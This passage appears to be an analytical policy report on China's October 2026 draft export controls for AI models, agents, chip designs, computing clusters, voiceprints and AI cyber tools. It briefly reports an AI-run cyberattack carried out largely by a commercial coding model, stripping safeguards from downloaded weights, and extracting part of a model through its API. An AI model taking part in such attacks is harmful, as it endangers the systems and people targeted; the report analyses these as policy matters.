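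The reverse case would be more troublesome for companies. Suppose a start-up's model ranks twelfth in March, when the company signs a contract to install it abroad. In May, before delivery, an update lifts the model to ninth. If the rank at the time of export counts, the start-up now needs a licence, but the ordinary procedure requires it to apply before negotiating, and it has already signed. If it delivers the March version instead, someone has to decide whether that version has a separate rank.

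A developer could try to avoid the controls by staying out of public rankings until it has completed its foreign sales. 玉渊谭天's wording may prevent this, because capability that "reaches the level" of the top ten could include an unranked model. Officials would have to estimate that model's rank themselves.

玉渊谭天 says the numerical criteria spare companies from guessing what regulators want. That is mostly true of size but only partly true of computation. MOFCOM could reduce the guesswork about rank by naming a ranking and a reference date, or by publishing its own list of restricted models every few months.

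### The same number in American rules

The figure of 10^26 operations first became prominent in American regulation. MOFCOM says it took common international practice into account, and on this point the draft closely resembles the American rules.

| Rule | What the figure triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
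| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Export licences for the weights of closed models | Abandoned in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Transparency and incident reporting, with further duties for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Export licences for a model's core technologies | Proposed |

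The Diffusion Framework is the nearest equivalent, because it also concerned exports. A Chinese translation by the think tank CCID (赛迪智库), *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), appears on a MOFCOM website. The translators wrote that they hoped it would help the relevant government departments. The ministries had this Chinese-language example of a licensing rule for model weights more than a year before they published the draft, though this does not prove that they copied the figure.

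The American export rule did not cover open-weight models, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the controlled group would have shrunk as open models improved. China's top-ten test would not narrow in this way, because there are always ten models in the top ten, however good open models become.

California's SB 53 requires developers that pass the threshold to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, but it does not restrict exports. It is more precise about what to count. It covers integer as well as floating-point operations, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. 荣's summary of the Chinese threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

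Under the American rules, computation is the only technical measure that brings a general-purpose model within scope, so a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, would fall outside all three. It would also be just below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Under China's draft, the same model would need an export licence because of its size.

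## Agents, chips, computing clusters and information processing

A company whose models stay below every threshold may still need an export licence for the software that turns a model into an agent, for a chip design, or for the methods that make thousands of chips work together. The draft also prohibits exporting some agents because of what customers use them for.

The table lists these technologies as 荣, Token Runner and Global Times describe them. It leaves out malicious code and vulnerability discovery.

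| Technology | Entry | Proposed status | Reported threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance agents | 266505X | Restricted | Set levels of planning, teamwork, tool use or real-time decision-making |
| The same agents, for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | – | Prohibited | As for 266505X |
| AI chip design | 266506X | Restricted | 14-nanometre manufacturing or finer; advanced packaging |
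| Design of flash memory and working memory | – | Restricted | Advanced features such as bonding |
| Technology for large computing clusters | 266507X | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator cards |
| AI information processing; voiceprint recognition | – | Restricted | None reported |

### What counts as a high-performance agent

Chinese government guidelines from May 2026, in a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, define agents as systems with autonomous "perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Most agents consist of a large model and software around it. The model proposes an action, such as searching a database, and the software performs it and returns the result. The model then chooses its next action.

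荣 thinks Manus, an AI agent, was a major reason for the new controls. Its developers built it in China, moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell the company to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's investment-review office blocked the sale in April 2026. The Catalogue had no entry specifically for agents, so adding one would give officials another way to stop such a deal if the technology was still in China.

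Entry 266505X has two sets of thresholds, by 荣's account. The first covers three abilities, and meeting the threshold for any one of them is enough to make an agent restricted:

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in splitting the task and 90% success on the subtasks |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working together at once | At most twice the time a single agent takes, with at least 85% consistency |
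| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, and 90% success when combining three or more kinds |

An agent apparently has to meet all the figures in any one row of the table to need a licence. An agent that works alone with 40 tools would still need one if it planned well enough.

**Planning.** An agent could meet the 90% success threshold and still be too unreliable for most customers, because errors add up over a long chain of subtasks. If each of 20 subtasks has a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, and the agent cannot repair its mistakes, it completes the whole chain only 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). To complete half of such chains, it would need a 96.6% success rate on each subtask.

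**Teamwork.** The time limit makes more sense if each of the 60 agents has its own task than if they all share one. Agents sharing a task should finish sooner than a single agent, so allowing them twice as long would exclude almost nothing. With separate tasks, the group would complete 60 tasks in the time a single agent needs for two, which is 30 times as fast. "Consistency" might mean that the agents reach the same conclusions, or that they do not undo each other's work, for instance when two edit the same file.

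**Tool use.** A tool can be anything the agent operates through software, such as a calendar, a payment service or a customer database. The requirement to combine tools is strict because errors add up. An agent that picks each tool with 90% accuracy gets three in a row right only 73% of the time, and would need about 96.5% accuracy per tool to get all three right 90% of the time. Because the threshold refers to "third-party" tools, an Alibaba agent that used 300 of Alibaba's own shopping, map and payment services might not meet it.

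### Agents that decide in real time

An agent can also be restricted under the second set of thresholds, but only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- it plans at least 20 steps deep, or runs at least 10 agents at once
- it makes complex decisions within 200 milliseconds as the situation changes, and controls at least 10 units
- it outperforms 90% of humans on a standard benchmark for games or similar contests

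Two hundred milliseconds is about as fast as a person can react to something they see. Agents built on large language models usually take seconds to decide, so these conditions mainly concern a different kind of AI, such as one that might steer a drone swarm or play a fast strategy game.

荣 places this part of the entry among controls on military and dual-use technology, but notes that it could also affect game companies. According to 荣, systems from NetEase and Tencent already play complex video games better than 99% of top professionals. The companies could keep selling the games abroad, but a licence for the decision-making engine behind them would come under review.

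The condition on units may exclude some of these systems. In *Honor of Kings*, one of the games 荣 mentions, each team has five heroes, so an AI that plays one side controls only half the required number. A *StarCraft II* player commands dozens of units. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of that game's active players in 2019, so the requirement to beat 90% of humans is not very demanding there.

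### When a restricted agent becomes prohibited

The draft would ban companies from exporting high-performance agents that are "specially or mainly" for highly sensitive uses. The text published by 华尔街见闻 gives critical information infrastructure, defence and core government work as examples. According to 玉渊谭天, the same technology faces stricter or looser control depending on where and for whom it is used.

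The agent must also meet the thresholds in entry 266505X, so neither entry would cover a simple agent that sorts a ministry's post. The ban on models trained on core data has no such thresholds.

Suppose a software company sells a general office agent and builds a version that schedules repairs for a Chinese power grid. If both meet the thresholds, the company can apply for a licence to export the office agent but cannot export the grid version.

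"Mainly" is harder to apply. If the office agent's first customers were two ministries and a private retailer, officials could measure its main use by number of customers, revenue or hours of work. The Chinese wording could refer to what the company designed the agent for or to what customers actually do with it. If actual use counts, the agent could become exportable simply because the company won more private customers.

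Chinese law also defines critical infrastructure broadly. Regulations from 2021 include important systems in finance, transport, energy, water and telecommunications, so a high-performance agent designed to run a bank's core systems could fall under the ban.

It is also unclear whose infrastructure the ban covers. The entry on large models refers to "our country's" core data, but the published wording on agents says only "national" critical information infrastructure. A Chinese company that develops an agent for a Saudi electricity grid would need a licence to export it if "national" means China's, and could not export it at all if the word means any country's. The narrower reading fits the security argument better, because an agent built for the Chinese grid, unlike one built for a Saudi grid, may contain details of how China's grid works and where it is vulnerable.

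### Do commercial agents already meet the thresholds?

荣 writes that agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu might need licences if the companies transferred or installed them abroad. The article cites no test results.

Some agents appear to be at or near the thresholds, based on their developers' own figures. Moonshot AI said in January 2026 that its Kimi K2.5 model could direct up to 100 agents at once and finish tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Those figures meet the teamwork requirements for number and speed, but do not show how consistent the agents are. An earlier Moonshot model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. One subtask may take many calls, but such a system could probably complete chains of 20 subtasks.

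Tool use is harder to judge because scores depend heavily on the set-up. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model scored 79.5% on tests with large collections of tools, and 88.1% when software let it search the collection first. The higher score is within two percentage points of the draft's threshold for choosing tools, and developers have since released stronger models.

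The choice of benchmark matters just as much, because an agent might succeed at 95% of subtasks when it books business trips but 70% when it repairs unfamiliar software. For large models, the annex refers to "mainstream public evaluations" at the time of export, according to Token Runner. The published accounts of the agent entry do not mention any benchmark.

Companies normally advertise their best results, but exporters have an incentive to report lower scores to MOFCOM because these could spare them a licence application. A company might tell customers that its agent chooses the right tool 95% of the time, but submit results to MOFCOM from a harder test on which it scores 88%. Officials could compare the two claims, but they would still need to run their own test to resolve the discrepancy.

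China has begun to standardise and evaluate agents. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026) describes seven national standards for connecting agents, covering subjects such as identity, interaction and tool calling. Common rules for calling tools would make it easier to test different agents on the same tasks, but these standards cover how agents connect rather than how well they perform. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, released its first agent evaluations in July 2026, according to a press release from the AI company Unisound. The evaluations it describes cover security and trustworthiness, so the institute would need other tests to check the draft's figures.

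Even with an agreed benchmark, companies could adjust their products to stay below the limits. A developer could ship an agent that runs at most 59 copies of itself and connects to 199 tools. If the customer could raise both numbers in a settings file, the restriction would achieve little. Officials would have to decide whether to assess the agent as delivered or as the customer could easily configure it.

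Another difficult case is a company that exports only the software around the model. Whether the software exceeds the thresholds could depend on how strong a model the foreign customer connects to it. The draft covers planning, teamwork and tool calling as technologies in their own right, so the software might need a licence even without a model, but someone would still have to choose a model to test it with.

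The leading Chinese general-purpose agents probably already meet at least one of the three alternative thresholds. Many narrower products meet none of them; a customer-service agent with a dozen tools and a fixed set of short procedures, for example, would be well below all three. A company that adapts a published open-source agent such as OpenClaw would mainly have to check its own additions, since the published code is exempt.

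### Chip design

The chip controls apply to designs and not to finished chips. Companies could send designs to foreign factories under the proposed automatic licences.

The draft divides its controls on chip designs into processors, flash memory and working memory. Features that can make a design restricted include manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below, support for floating-point operations, advanced packaging and bonding. Almost every modern processor supports floating-point operations, so that feature presumably counts only in combination with others.

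"14 nanometres" names a manufacturing generation. Smaller numbers indicate newer generations, which generally fit more transistors into the same area and use less energy per calculation. Phones have contained 14-nanometre chips since 2015, so the limit covers practically all current AI processors for data centres. 荣 also considers the limit low, and expects it to cover designs by Cambricon, Horizon Robotics and Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon.

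Global Times specifically mentions the design of 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips. These terms describe how manufacturers combine several pieces of silicon in one package:

- In a **2.5D design**, the pieces lie side by side on a thin base layer with very fine wiring.
- In a **3D design**, they lie on top of each other, with vertical connections between them.

Both of them shorten the distance between the processor and its memory and allow many more connections. This matters because an AI processor often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

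A dense model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the processor has to read all of it to produce one token for a single user. An Nvidia H100, which uses a 2.5D package with stacked memory, can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most 48 tokens a second. With ordinary server memory at 300 gigabytes a second, the same processor would produce about four. Serving many users at once produces more tokens per read, but memory speed remains an important limit.

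Packaging is especially valuable to Chinese designers because American controls limit their access to the most advanced manufacturing. It lets them partly compensate by joining several less advanced chips into a larger processor.

Three-dimensional flash memory keeps data when the power is off, and its storage cells are stacked in hundreds of layers to fit more data into each chip. AI developers use it to store training data and to save copies of a model during training, so that they can resume after a fault. Each copy of a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 28 terabytes if the developer saves 14 bytes per parameter, as is common. Slow storage delays training and makes models slower to start, but it usually affects the speed of answers much less than slow working memory does.

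CSET attributes the battery controls to China's confidence in its technological lead. That explanation fits AI processors less well, since Chinese designs still generally trail Nvidia's. 荣 instead thinks the processor controls are mainly meant to stop foreign investors from using joint ventures to take Chinese designs out of the country.

Flash memory is closer to the battery case. South Korean media reported in February 2025 that Samsung had licensed patents from the Chinese manufacturer YMTC for bonding, a method of joining separately made layers of a chip. If the draft covers the technique, a similar deal would need a Chinese export licence. Publication of the patents does not give Samsung the right to use the invention, though YMTC might argue that it puts them in the public domain. China's Ministry of Commerce also lists licensing intellectual property for use abroad among the exports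 that companies must now register.

### Computing clusters

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of chips at once. The draft restricts technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, the circuit boards that carry AI chips. This includes technology for high-speed links, communication scheduling, fault tolerance and the use of different chips in one cluster.

The chips need high-speed links because they constantly exchange results. In a common training method, each chip works on different examples, and the cluster then combines the adjustments that all the chips have calculated. If each chip calculates for one second and then sends 40 gigabytes, the transfer takes 0.8 seconds over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, and the chip is idle 44% of the time. At 450 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes 0.09 seconds and the idle time falls to 8%. 玉渊谭天 says the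 controls cover links between chips and between nodes, the separate machines in a cluster.

Communication scheduling reduces the waiting further by sending some results while the chips are still calculating others.

Fault tolerance becomes more important as a cluster grows. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster with 10,000 chips would be interrupted about every five hours. Without software to detect the fault, replace the failed part and resume from a recently saved copy of the model, a training run of several months would make little progress.

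Mixing chips is particularly useful in China, where companies may own both older Nvidia chips and newer Chinese ones. The software divides the work according to each chip's speed so that the fast chips do not have to wait for the slow ones.

According to 荣, a Chinese company would need a licence to supply a complete 10,000-card computing centre, including hardware and software, to a customer in the Middle East or South-East Asia. It would also need one to sell the source code of its cluster management system to a foreign company.

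The threshold is easier to check than those for agents, but it is unclear whether it refers to the cluster a company exports or the largest one its technology can support. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 of its Ascend chips into one system, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. One system is below the threshold, but two together exceed it. If Huawei licensed the linking technology to a foreign partner for one system, the partner might be able to use the same technology in a much larger cluster.

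### Information processing and voiceprints

Global Times reports that the draft would add voiceprint recognition and AI information processing to the existing controls on speech recognition and synthesis for Chinese and minority languages.

Voiceprint recognition identifies who is speaking, whereas speech recognition turns spoken words into text. A voiceprint system converts a recording into a list of numbers representing features of the voice, such as pitch and resonance, and compares it with a stored list. A bank can use this to check that a caller is the account holder. Police can compare an unknown voice with a large database, but this is much more prone to error. If a system wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of different voices, a search through a million stored voiceprints produces about 1,000 false matches.

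The new voiceprint entry would fill a gap left by the existing ones. The current speech points apply only to technology specialised for Chinese or minority languages. The new entry could also apply when a Chinese company licenses a voiceprint system for English speakers to a foreign bank.

Most of the new entries have a threshold. If this one does not, it could cover even the simple system that a smart speaker uses to tell family members apart. The manufacturer could still sell the speakers abroad, but would need a licence to let a foreign competitor use the recognition technology.

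The name "AI information processing" is too broad to show what the ministries would control, since almost all AI processes information. The entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery probably also belong to this group, because they do not fit under models, agents or clusters.

Voice cloning, in which a system imitates a particular person's voice from a short recording, is difficult to classify. Many such systems first extract a kind of voiceprint and then generate speech to match it. An English voice-cloning model would fall outside the existing control point on speech synthesis, but a company exporting one might still need a licence under the draft if the ministries treat the extraction step as voiceprint recognition.

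## Malicious code, vulnerability discovery and the national-security argument

Two of the AI entries deal directly with cyberattacks. One bans the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The other requires a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities, the software flaws through which an attacker can break in. MOFCOM centres its security case for all 23 AI entries on the malicious-code ban, although many of the others have little to do with hacking.

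### What the two entries cover

Malicious code is software that harms a computer or its owner, for example by stealing passwords or locking files until the owner pays. Security programs recognise known malicious code partly by its fingerprint, a number calculated from the file. Mutation changes the file without changing what the code does, so the old fingerprint no longer matches.

Attackers mutated malicious code long before they had AI. The Chinese security firm Antiy (安天) counted about 124 million new malicious programs in 2025, according to its annual review, *2025网络安全威胁的回顾与展望* (2026). The firm limits how many mutated copies of one program it counts so that they don't inflate the total.

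The wording of the prohibited entry is not quite settled. In the answers that Xinhuanet published, MOFCOM's spokesperson first calls the technology "AI-driven" and later describes the AI as driving it "autonomously". Xinhua's summary of those answers omits "autonomously". If autonomy is part of the legal test, a tool that writes malicious code only on a programmer's instructions might fall outside the ban. Otherwise, the ban could in theory cover any coding model whose safeguards fail. The proposed ban on agents applies only to those "specially or mainly" for sensitive uses, and a similar phrase here would exempt ordinary coding tools.

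The Catalogue's 2020 entry already restricts both kinds of technique. The draft therefore mostly repeats an existing rule on vulnerability discovery, but its new AI entries include exemptions and automatic licences that the 2020 entry lacks. A company that publishes an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities might meet the new entry's conditions and still need an ordinary licence under the 2020 entry, unless the ministries decide which entry takes priority.

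### Why the draft bans one and licenses the other

A software flaw has to be found before anyone can repair or exploit it. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude model had written mathematical proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. According to 钛媒体, the proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered and fixed hundreds of bugs, some of which had survived trillions of tests.

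China also benefits when foreign programmers use Chinese tools to find software flaws, because it uses the same software as everyone else. On 21 October 2026, websites around the world shut down because of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of sites use. Wikipedia and Nintendo's services were among those affected, according to 东方财富网's *PHP安全漏洞背后的AI变量* (2026), and authorities in China, the United States and Japan told operators to install the patch or consider going offline.

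Export licensing lets officials ask who will use a tool and on whose software. In June 2026, the Chinese security company 360 presented an AI agent for finding software flaws. At the same event, the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, warned that AI was moving cyberattacks to "machine speed", as reported in ITBear's *政企面临AI时代漏洞大爆发，360推出“倚天屠龙”智能体安全体系* (2026). Under the draft, 360 could apply for permission to license the agent to a bank in Singapore, and officials could refuse permission to supply it to a buyer they did not trust.

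Malicious code also has defensive uses, though fewer. Security teams attack their own networks to test their defences, and a system that keeps producing new variants of malicious code would be useful for this. A Chinese firm could not export such a system, even to a foreign central bank.

Other countries have made a similar distinction. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western states that coordinates export controls and does not include China, agreed to control technology for developing "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that the rule would stop them from warning each other about flaws, and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

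The line between the vulnerability-discovery and malicious-code entries is hard to apply because many modern tools both find flaws and write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. Attackers need exploits, but defenders also write them to prove that a flaw is real and needs urgent repair. If a tool finds a flaw and automatically writes a harmless demonstration, officials could treat the whole tool as vulnerability discovery, or treat the part that writes the demonstration as prohibited malicious code. It is unclear from the reported names of the entries which classification would apply.

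China regulates information about security flaws separately from the tools that find them. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may share an undisclosed flaw with a foreign party other than the product's maker. A Chinese firm that used its tool in China to search a foreign customer's software would not be exporting the tool, but it would still have to consider this rule before handing over the results.

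### MOFCOM's argument

The spokesperson's case for controlling the AI technologies comes down to four premises:

1. Attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, or to get around security defences.
2. Non-state actors or malicious organisations could obtain it.
3. Export controls reduce the danger of misuse.
4. AI must always remain under human control.

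The third is implicit. The spokesperson says that "necessary management" will prevent abuse, without explaining how much an export rule can achieve.

### How capable AI has become

Events in 2026 bear out the first premise. In April, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. A review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The largest advance was therefore in exploiting flaws, the step that falls between China's two entries.

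Chinese models are close behind in finding flaws, at least on one test. The security company Semgrep gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, a score of about 39%, compared with 32–37% for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The score, called F1, combines the share of real flaws that a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct:

F1 = 2 × correct reports ÷ (real flaws + all reports)

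If a program had 100 flaws, a tool that made 210 reports and got 60 right would score 39%. A defender would have to sort through 150 false alarms and would still miss 40 flaws. An attacker may need only one of the 60, so a tool with a low score can still be dangerous.

The test does not show that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos. SecureWorld notes that some of Zhipu's broader claims of parity lack independent confirmation, and that GLM-5.2 still trails the best American models in general reasoning. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it almost as proficient as Mythos at finding flaws, but that comparison does not cover exploiting them.

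The objection to the first premise is that general models have these abilities, so a ban on a special technology for malicious code misses the source of the danger. In a November 2025 statement quoted by the newsletter Computer Newsletter Attack (2025), Anthropic disclosed what it considered the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI carried out with little human involvement. The attackers, whom Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product. 安天 describes the same trend among hacking groups more broadly, which used to have AI write individual pieces of malicious code but now often let it plan and run much of an operation while a person supervises.

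MOFCOM could reply that specialised training and software make a general model a much better weapon, and that other entries in the draft already cover the strongest general models. The first claim is plausible. The second is weaker, because size, training computation and overall rank measure hacking ability only indirectly. A small model trained to find flaws could stay below all three thresholds, and then only the cyber entries would cover it.

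### Who could obtain the technology

The second premise is easy to accept, since criminals already trade in attack tools. 安天 describes a group called 游蛇, also known as Silver Fox, that attacks users in China and sells or rents its methods and tools to other criminals. Such a group will not apply for an export licence, so controls can only affect law-abiding companies, although these are also the most likely to have the best technology.

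A more serious difficulty is that the draft does not restrict published technology. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, one day after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models because of their cyber abilities. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) concluded that no export order could restrict a model that anyone can download. The article was about American controls, but the point applies equally to Chinese ones. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that the weights of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, were also available for download by 22 October.

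The exclusion is sensible for files that are already public, because a government cannot recall them once thousands of people have copied them. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, however, and the spokesperson does not exclude vulnerability discovery from these. A company could therefore publish a flaw-finding tool to everyone, including criminals, almost as soon as it had filed the form, but would have to go through the ordinary procedure of about nine weeks to license the same tool privately to one well-known foreign bank.

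The security benefit of openness partly justifies this, since defenders everywhere get the tool at the same time as attackers. But that is a reason to let the technology spread, which conflicts with the aim of keeping it out of the wrong hands. The ministries could resolve the conflict by excluding the restricted cyber entry from automatic licensing. The problem should not arise for malicious code, which would be prohibited.

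### Whether foreign technology cancels the effect

An export ban does little if attackers can get similar tools elsewhere. In a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. The finalists agreed to publish their systems as open source. A hostile group that China refused to supply could build on these systems or try to misuse an American model.

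There are two decent replies. First, substitutes are often worse for the attacker. Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards and work unobserved, but a company that runs its own model can detect abuse and close the account. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) also describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Second, delay has value because defenders can use the time to repair their systems.

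However, the delay may be short. GLM-5.2 appeared about two months after Mythos Preview, and if the comparisons are roughly right, a lead in finding flaws now lasts months. Chinese controls would cause a longer delay if American companies and the US government also held back similar technology. MOFCOM says it wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI and the loss of control over it, but the draft does not depend on their cooperation.

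### Human control

The last premise conflates misuse, in which a person directs AI to do harm, with loss of control, in which an AI system does something that nobody intended. When a criminal uses AI to write malicious code, the AI is under human control, and the danger comes from the person controlling it.

Export rules are also an odd way to address loss of control. Moving a system abroad does not make it less predictable, and the draft does not limit the use of any of these technologies inside China. China has other rules for AI at home, and those would have to address the risk of losing control.

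The premise fits the malicious-code entry best if "autonomously" stays in the text. Code that copies and changes itself can spread further than its author planned. In 1988 a student in the United States released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers because of a design mistake. A version that AI kept rewriting would be harder to stop, and could easily reach China if it started abroad.

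### How far the argument reaches

The danger of cyberattacks supports the reported AI entries to very different degrees.

| Proposed AI entry | Support from the cyberattack argument | Other likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Strong | – |
| Vulnerability discovery | Partial, since it also serves defence | – |
| Agents for infrastructure, defence and government | Partial | Keeping details of sensitive systems secret |
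| Large models trained on core or important data | Weak | Keeping the data secret |
| The most capable models and agents | Partial, since hacking ability tends to rise with general ability | Technological lead |
| Chip and memory design; computing clusters | Indirect | Technological lead |
| Voiceprint recognition | Weak | Unclear; possibly fraud or surveillance |

Secrecy is a security reason too, but it applies even to a model that cannot hack anything.

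MOFCOM could argue that a hostile state would use Chinese chips and clusters to train dangerous models. The US government makes this argument for its own chip controls. It is less convincing for Chinese designs, which generally trail American ones, and the spokesperson does not make it.

Two features of the draft fit the aim of protecting a technological lead better than that of preventing attacks. The first is the top-ten test for large models. If models improve, the eleventh-best model next year could be more dangerous than the fifth-best this year, yet its rank would not make it restricted. The second is MOFCOM's promise to remove technologies from the Catalogue once they are no longer advanced, since old attack tools still work against computers that nobody has updated. A defender of the security explanation could answer that the newest tools do the most damage because nobody has prepared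 for them, but this would hardly explain controls on memory chips.

Chinese commentators speak more openly about China's technological lead than MOFCOM does. Cui Fan spoke of stopping other countries from "cherry-picking" China's best technologies, and also told Global Times that the Catalogue safeguards China's "economic and technological rights and interests". China Daily lists protecting core technologies alongside national security. 荣 sees the start of a phase that puts "technological sovereignty" first, in which the state marks out its core assets before companies expand abroad. 荣 also expects the list to help China in international negotiations. Zhao Qiuyan, by contrast, told Global Times that the AI entries would prevent proliferation and keep technology from harming international peace.

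The July consultations are consistent with Cui's remarks. Officials discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese companies' AI technology, according to RANE, which cites Reuters. This would treat the loss of a commercial secret as a security matter in itself. Under such a broad definition, the security argument covers nearly all 23 entries, but the references to hackers and hostile groups explain only a few.

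## Which ways of selling a model abroad count as exporting technology

Companies can sell a large model abroad in several ways, from API access to installation on the customer's own computers. MOFCOM's spokesperson explained which of these would count as exporting technology once the revised Catalogue takes effect.

### The transfer test

The test is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. In the answers that 新华网 published, the spokesperson applied it to the usual ways of selling a large model:

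- **Outside the large-model controls:** API calls, apps and websites, software as a service (SaaS, finished software that the provider runs and the customer uses over the internet), and light versions that run on a user's own device.
- **Inside the controls:** local deployment, which means installing the model on computers abroad.
- **Inside, but eligible for an automatic licence:** local deployment where the risk is relatively controllable, for example on the company's own cloud abroad.

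During the July consultations, officials had already discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights but still meant to let overseas customers use the models as services, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura thinks Beijing wants research and intellectual property to stay at home while companies sell access to their models and run operations in other countries, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Reuters concluded that developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad, in a report AsiaOne carried as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

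Companies had less reason to be confident about this before October. In April 2026, 刘, 蒋 and colleagues wrote that officials were looking less at whether files physically left China and more at whether technical capability did. If officials took that approach far enough, it would cover API access, because a foreign customer can use almost all of a model's abilities through an API. The spokesperson's answer rules this out for restricted large models.

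The answer gives more detail about what is exempt than about what is controlled, as 玉渊谭天 noted with approval. It lists four exempt forms of sale but does not define "local deployment". It also covers only large models, so a company that sells an agent through an app would have to apply the general test to the agent's software, and any part of that software that runs on the customer's computer has left China.

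### Five ways to serve one bank

Suppose a firm in Hangzhou has trained a closed model with 2 trillion parameters on ordinary data. The model is restricted because of its size. A bank in Jakarta wants to use it to review loan applications.

| Arrangement | What leaves China | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| API | Answers | No licence |
| App for the bank's staff | Answers and the app's own code | No licence |
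| Dedicated server in a data centre the firm rents in Indonesia | The full weights, still under the firm's control | Licence; unclear whether an automatic one is available |
| Installation at the bank | The full weights, in the bank's hands | Ordinary licence |
| Small version on employees' phones | The weights of the small version | No licence if it counts as "light" |

**API and app.** The bank's computer sends the text of a loan application to Hangzhou, where the model processes it and returns an assessment. The bank receives only this assessment, which takes up about 3 kilobytes if it is 500 words long, and not the weights, which would take up 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter. The bank therefore cannot run the model on its own, and the firm can cut off access at any time. An app adds only buttons and menus, as would a SaaS product for reviewing loans that runs the model in the background.

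A model's answers can still reveal something about how it is built. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the company's API for less than $20. But they recovered only a small part of each model, and they relied on detailed data about the probability of each word, which a provider can withhold. For most purposes it is fair to treat selling API access as not exporting the technology.

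If the firm runs the model on a dedicated server in Indonesia, it needs a licence because it has moved the weights there, even though the bank receives exactly what it would receive through the API from Hangzhou. MOFCOM's rule therefore depends on where the model is located, not on what the customer receives. This is because someone with access to the server could try to copy the weights, and Chinese officials would have little power to stop them.

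If the firm owned the cloud, it could get an automatic licence. The spokesperson did not say whether a rented site also qualifies. Researchers at major Chinese labs have asked whether the rules cover training or running models on servers that foreign companies own, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes.

The firm could not avoid the licence by offering the Indonesian server as an "API", because the exemption would cover the bank's requests but not moving the model to that server. Software companies sometimes sell a private version of a SaaS product that they install in the customer's cloud account. If the installation included the restricted model, it would be local deployment, regardless of its name in the contract.

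**Installing the model at the bank** is the clearest export, because the bank could copy the weights, study them, retrain them and keep running them after the contract ended. The firm would have to go through the full two-round licensing procedure.

The firm might instead deliver the weights encrypted, on hardware designed to run the model without letting the bank read the files. The bank would then be much more like an API customer. Under American export rules, sending technical data abroad with end-to-end encryption generally does not count as an export if nobody there can obtain the key. MOFCOM has offered no equivalent rule. The firm could still argue for an automatic licence, since the spokesperson mentioned the company's own cloud only as an example of a case with controllable risk.

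Liu Hongmei, one of the Dacheng lawyers who took part in the consultations, told 玉渊谭天 that companies can apply for licences for restricted technologies and that the rules will not disrupt their plans abroad. Her assurance is more convincing for companies that sell access through an API, which is exempt, than for those that install models on customers' machines. Banks, hospitals and governments often want a model on their own machines because they do not want to send confidential records to another country, so the API exemption does little for developers who sell to them.

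### What counts as "light"

Unlike the other exempt cases, the small version on employees' phones does give the bank the model's weights. Neither the main text of the Ministry of Commerce's announcement nor the spokesperson's answers define "light".

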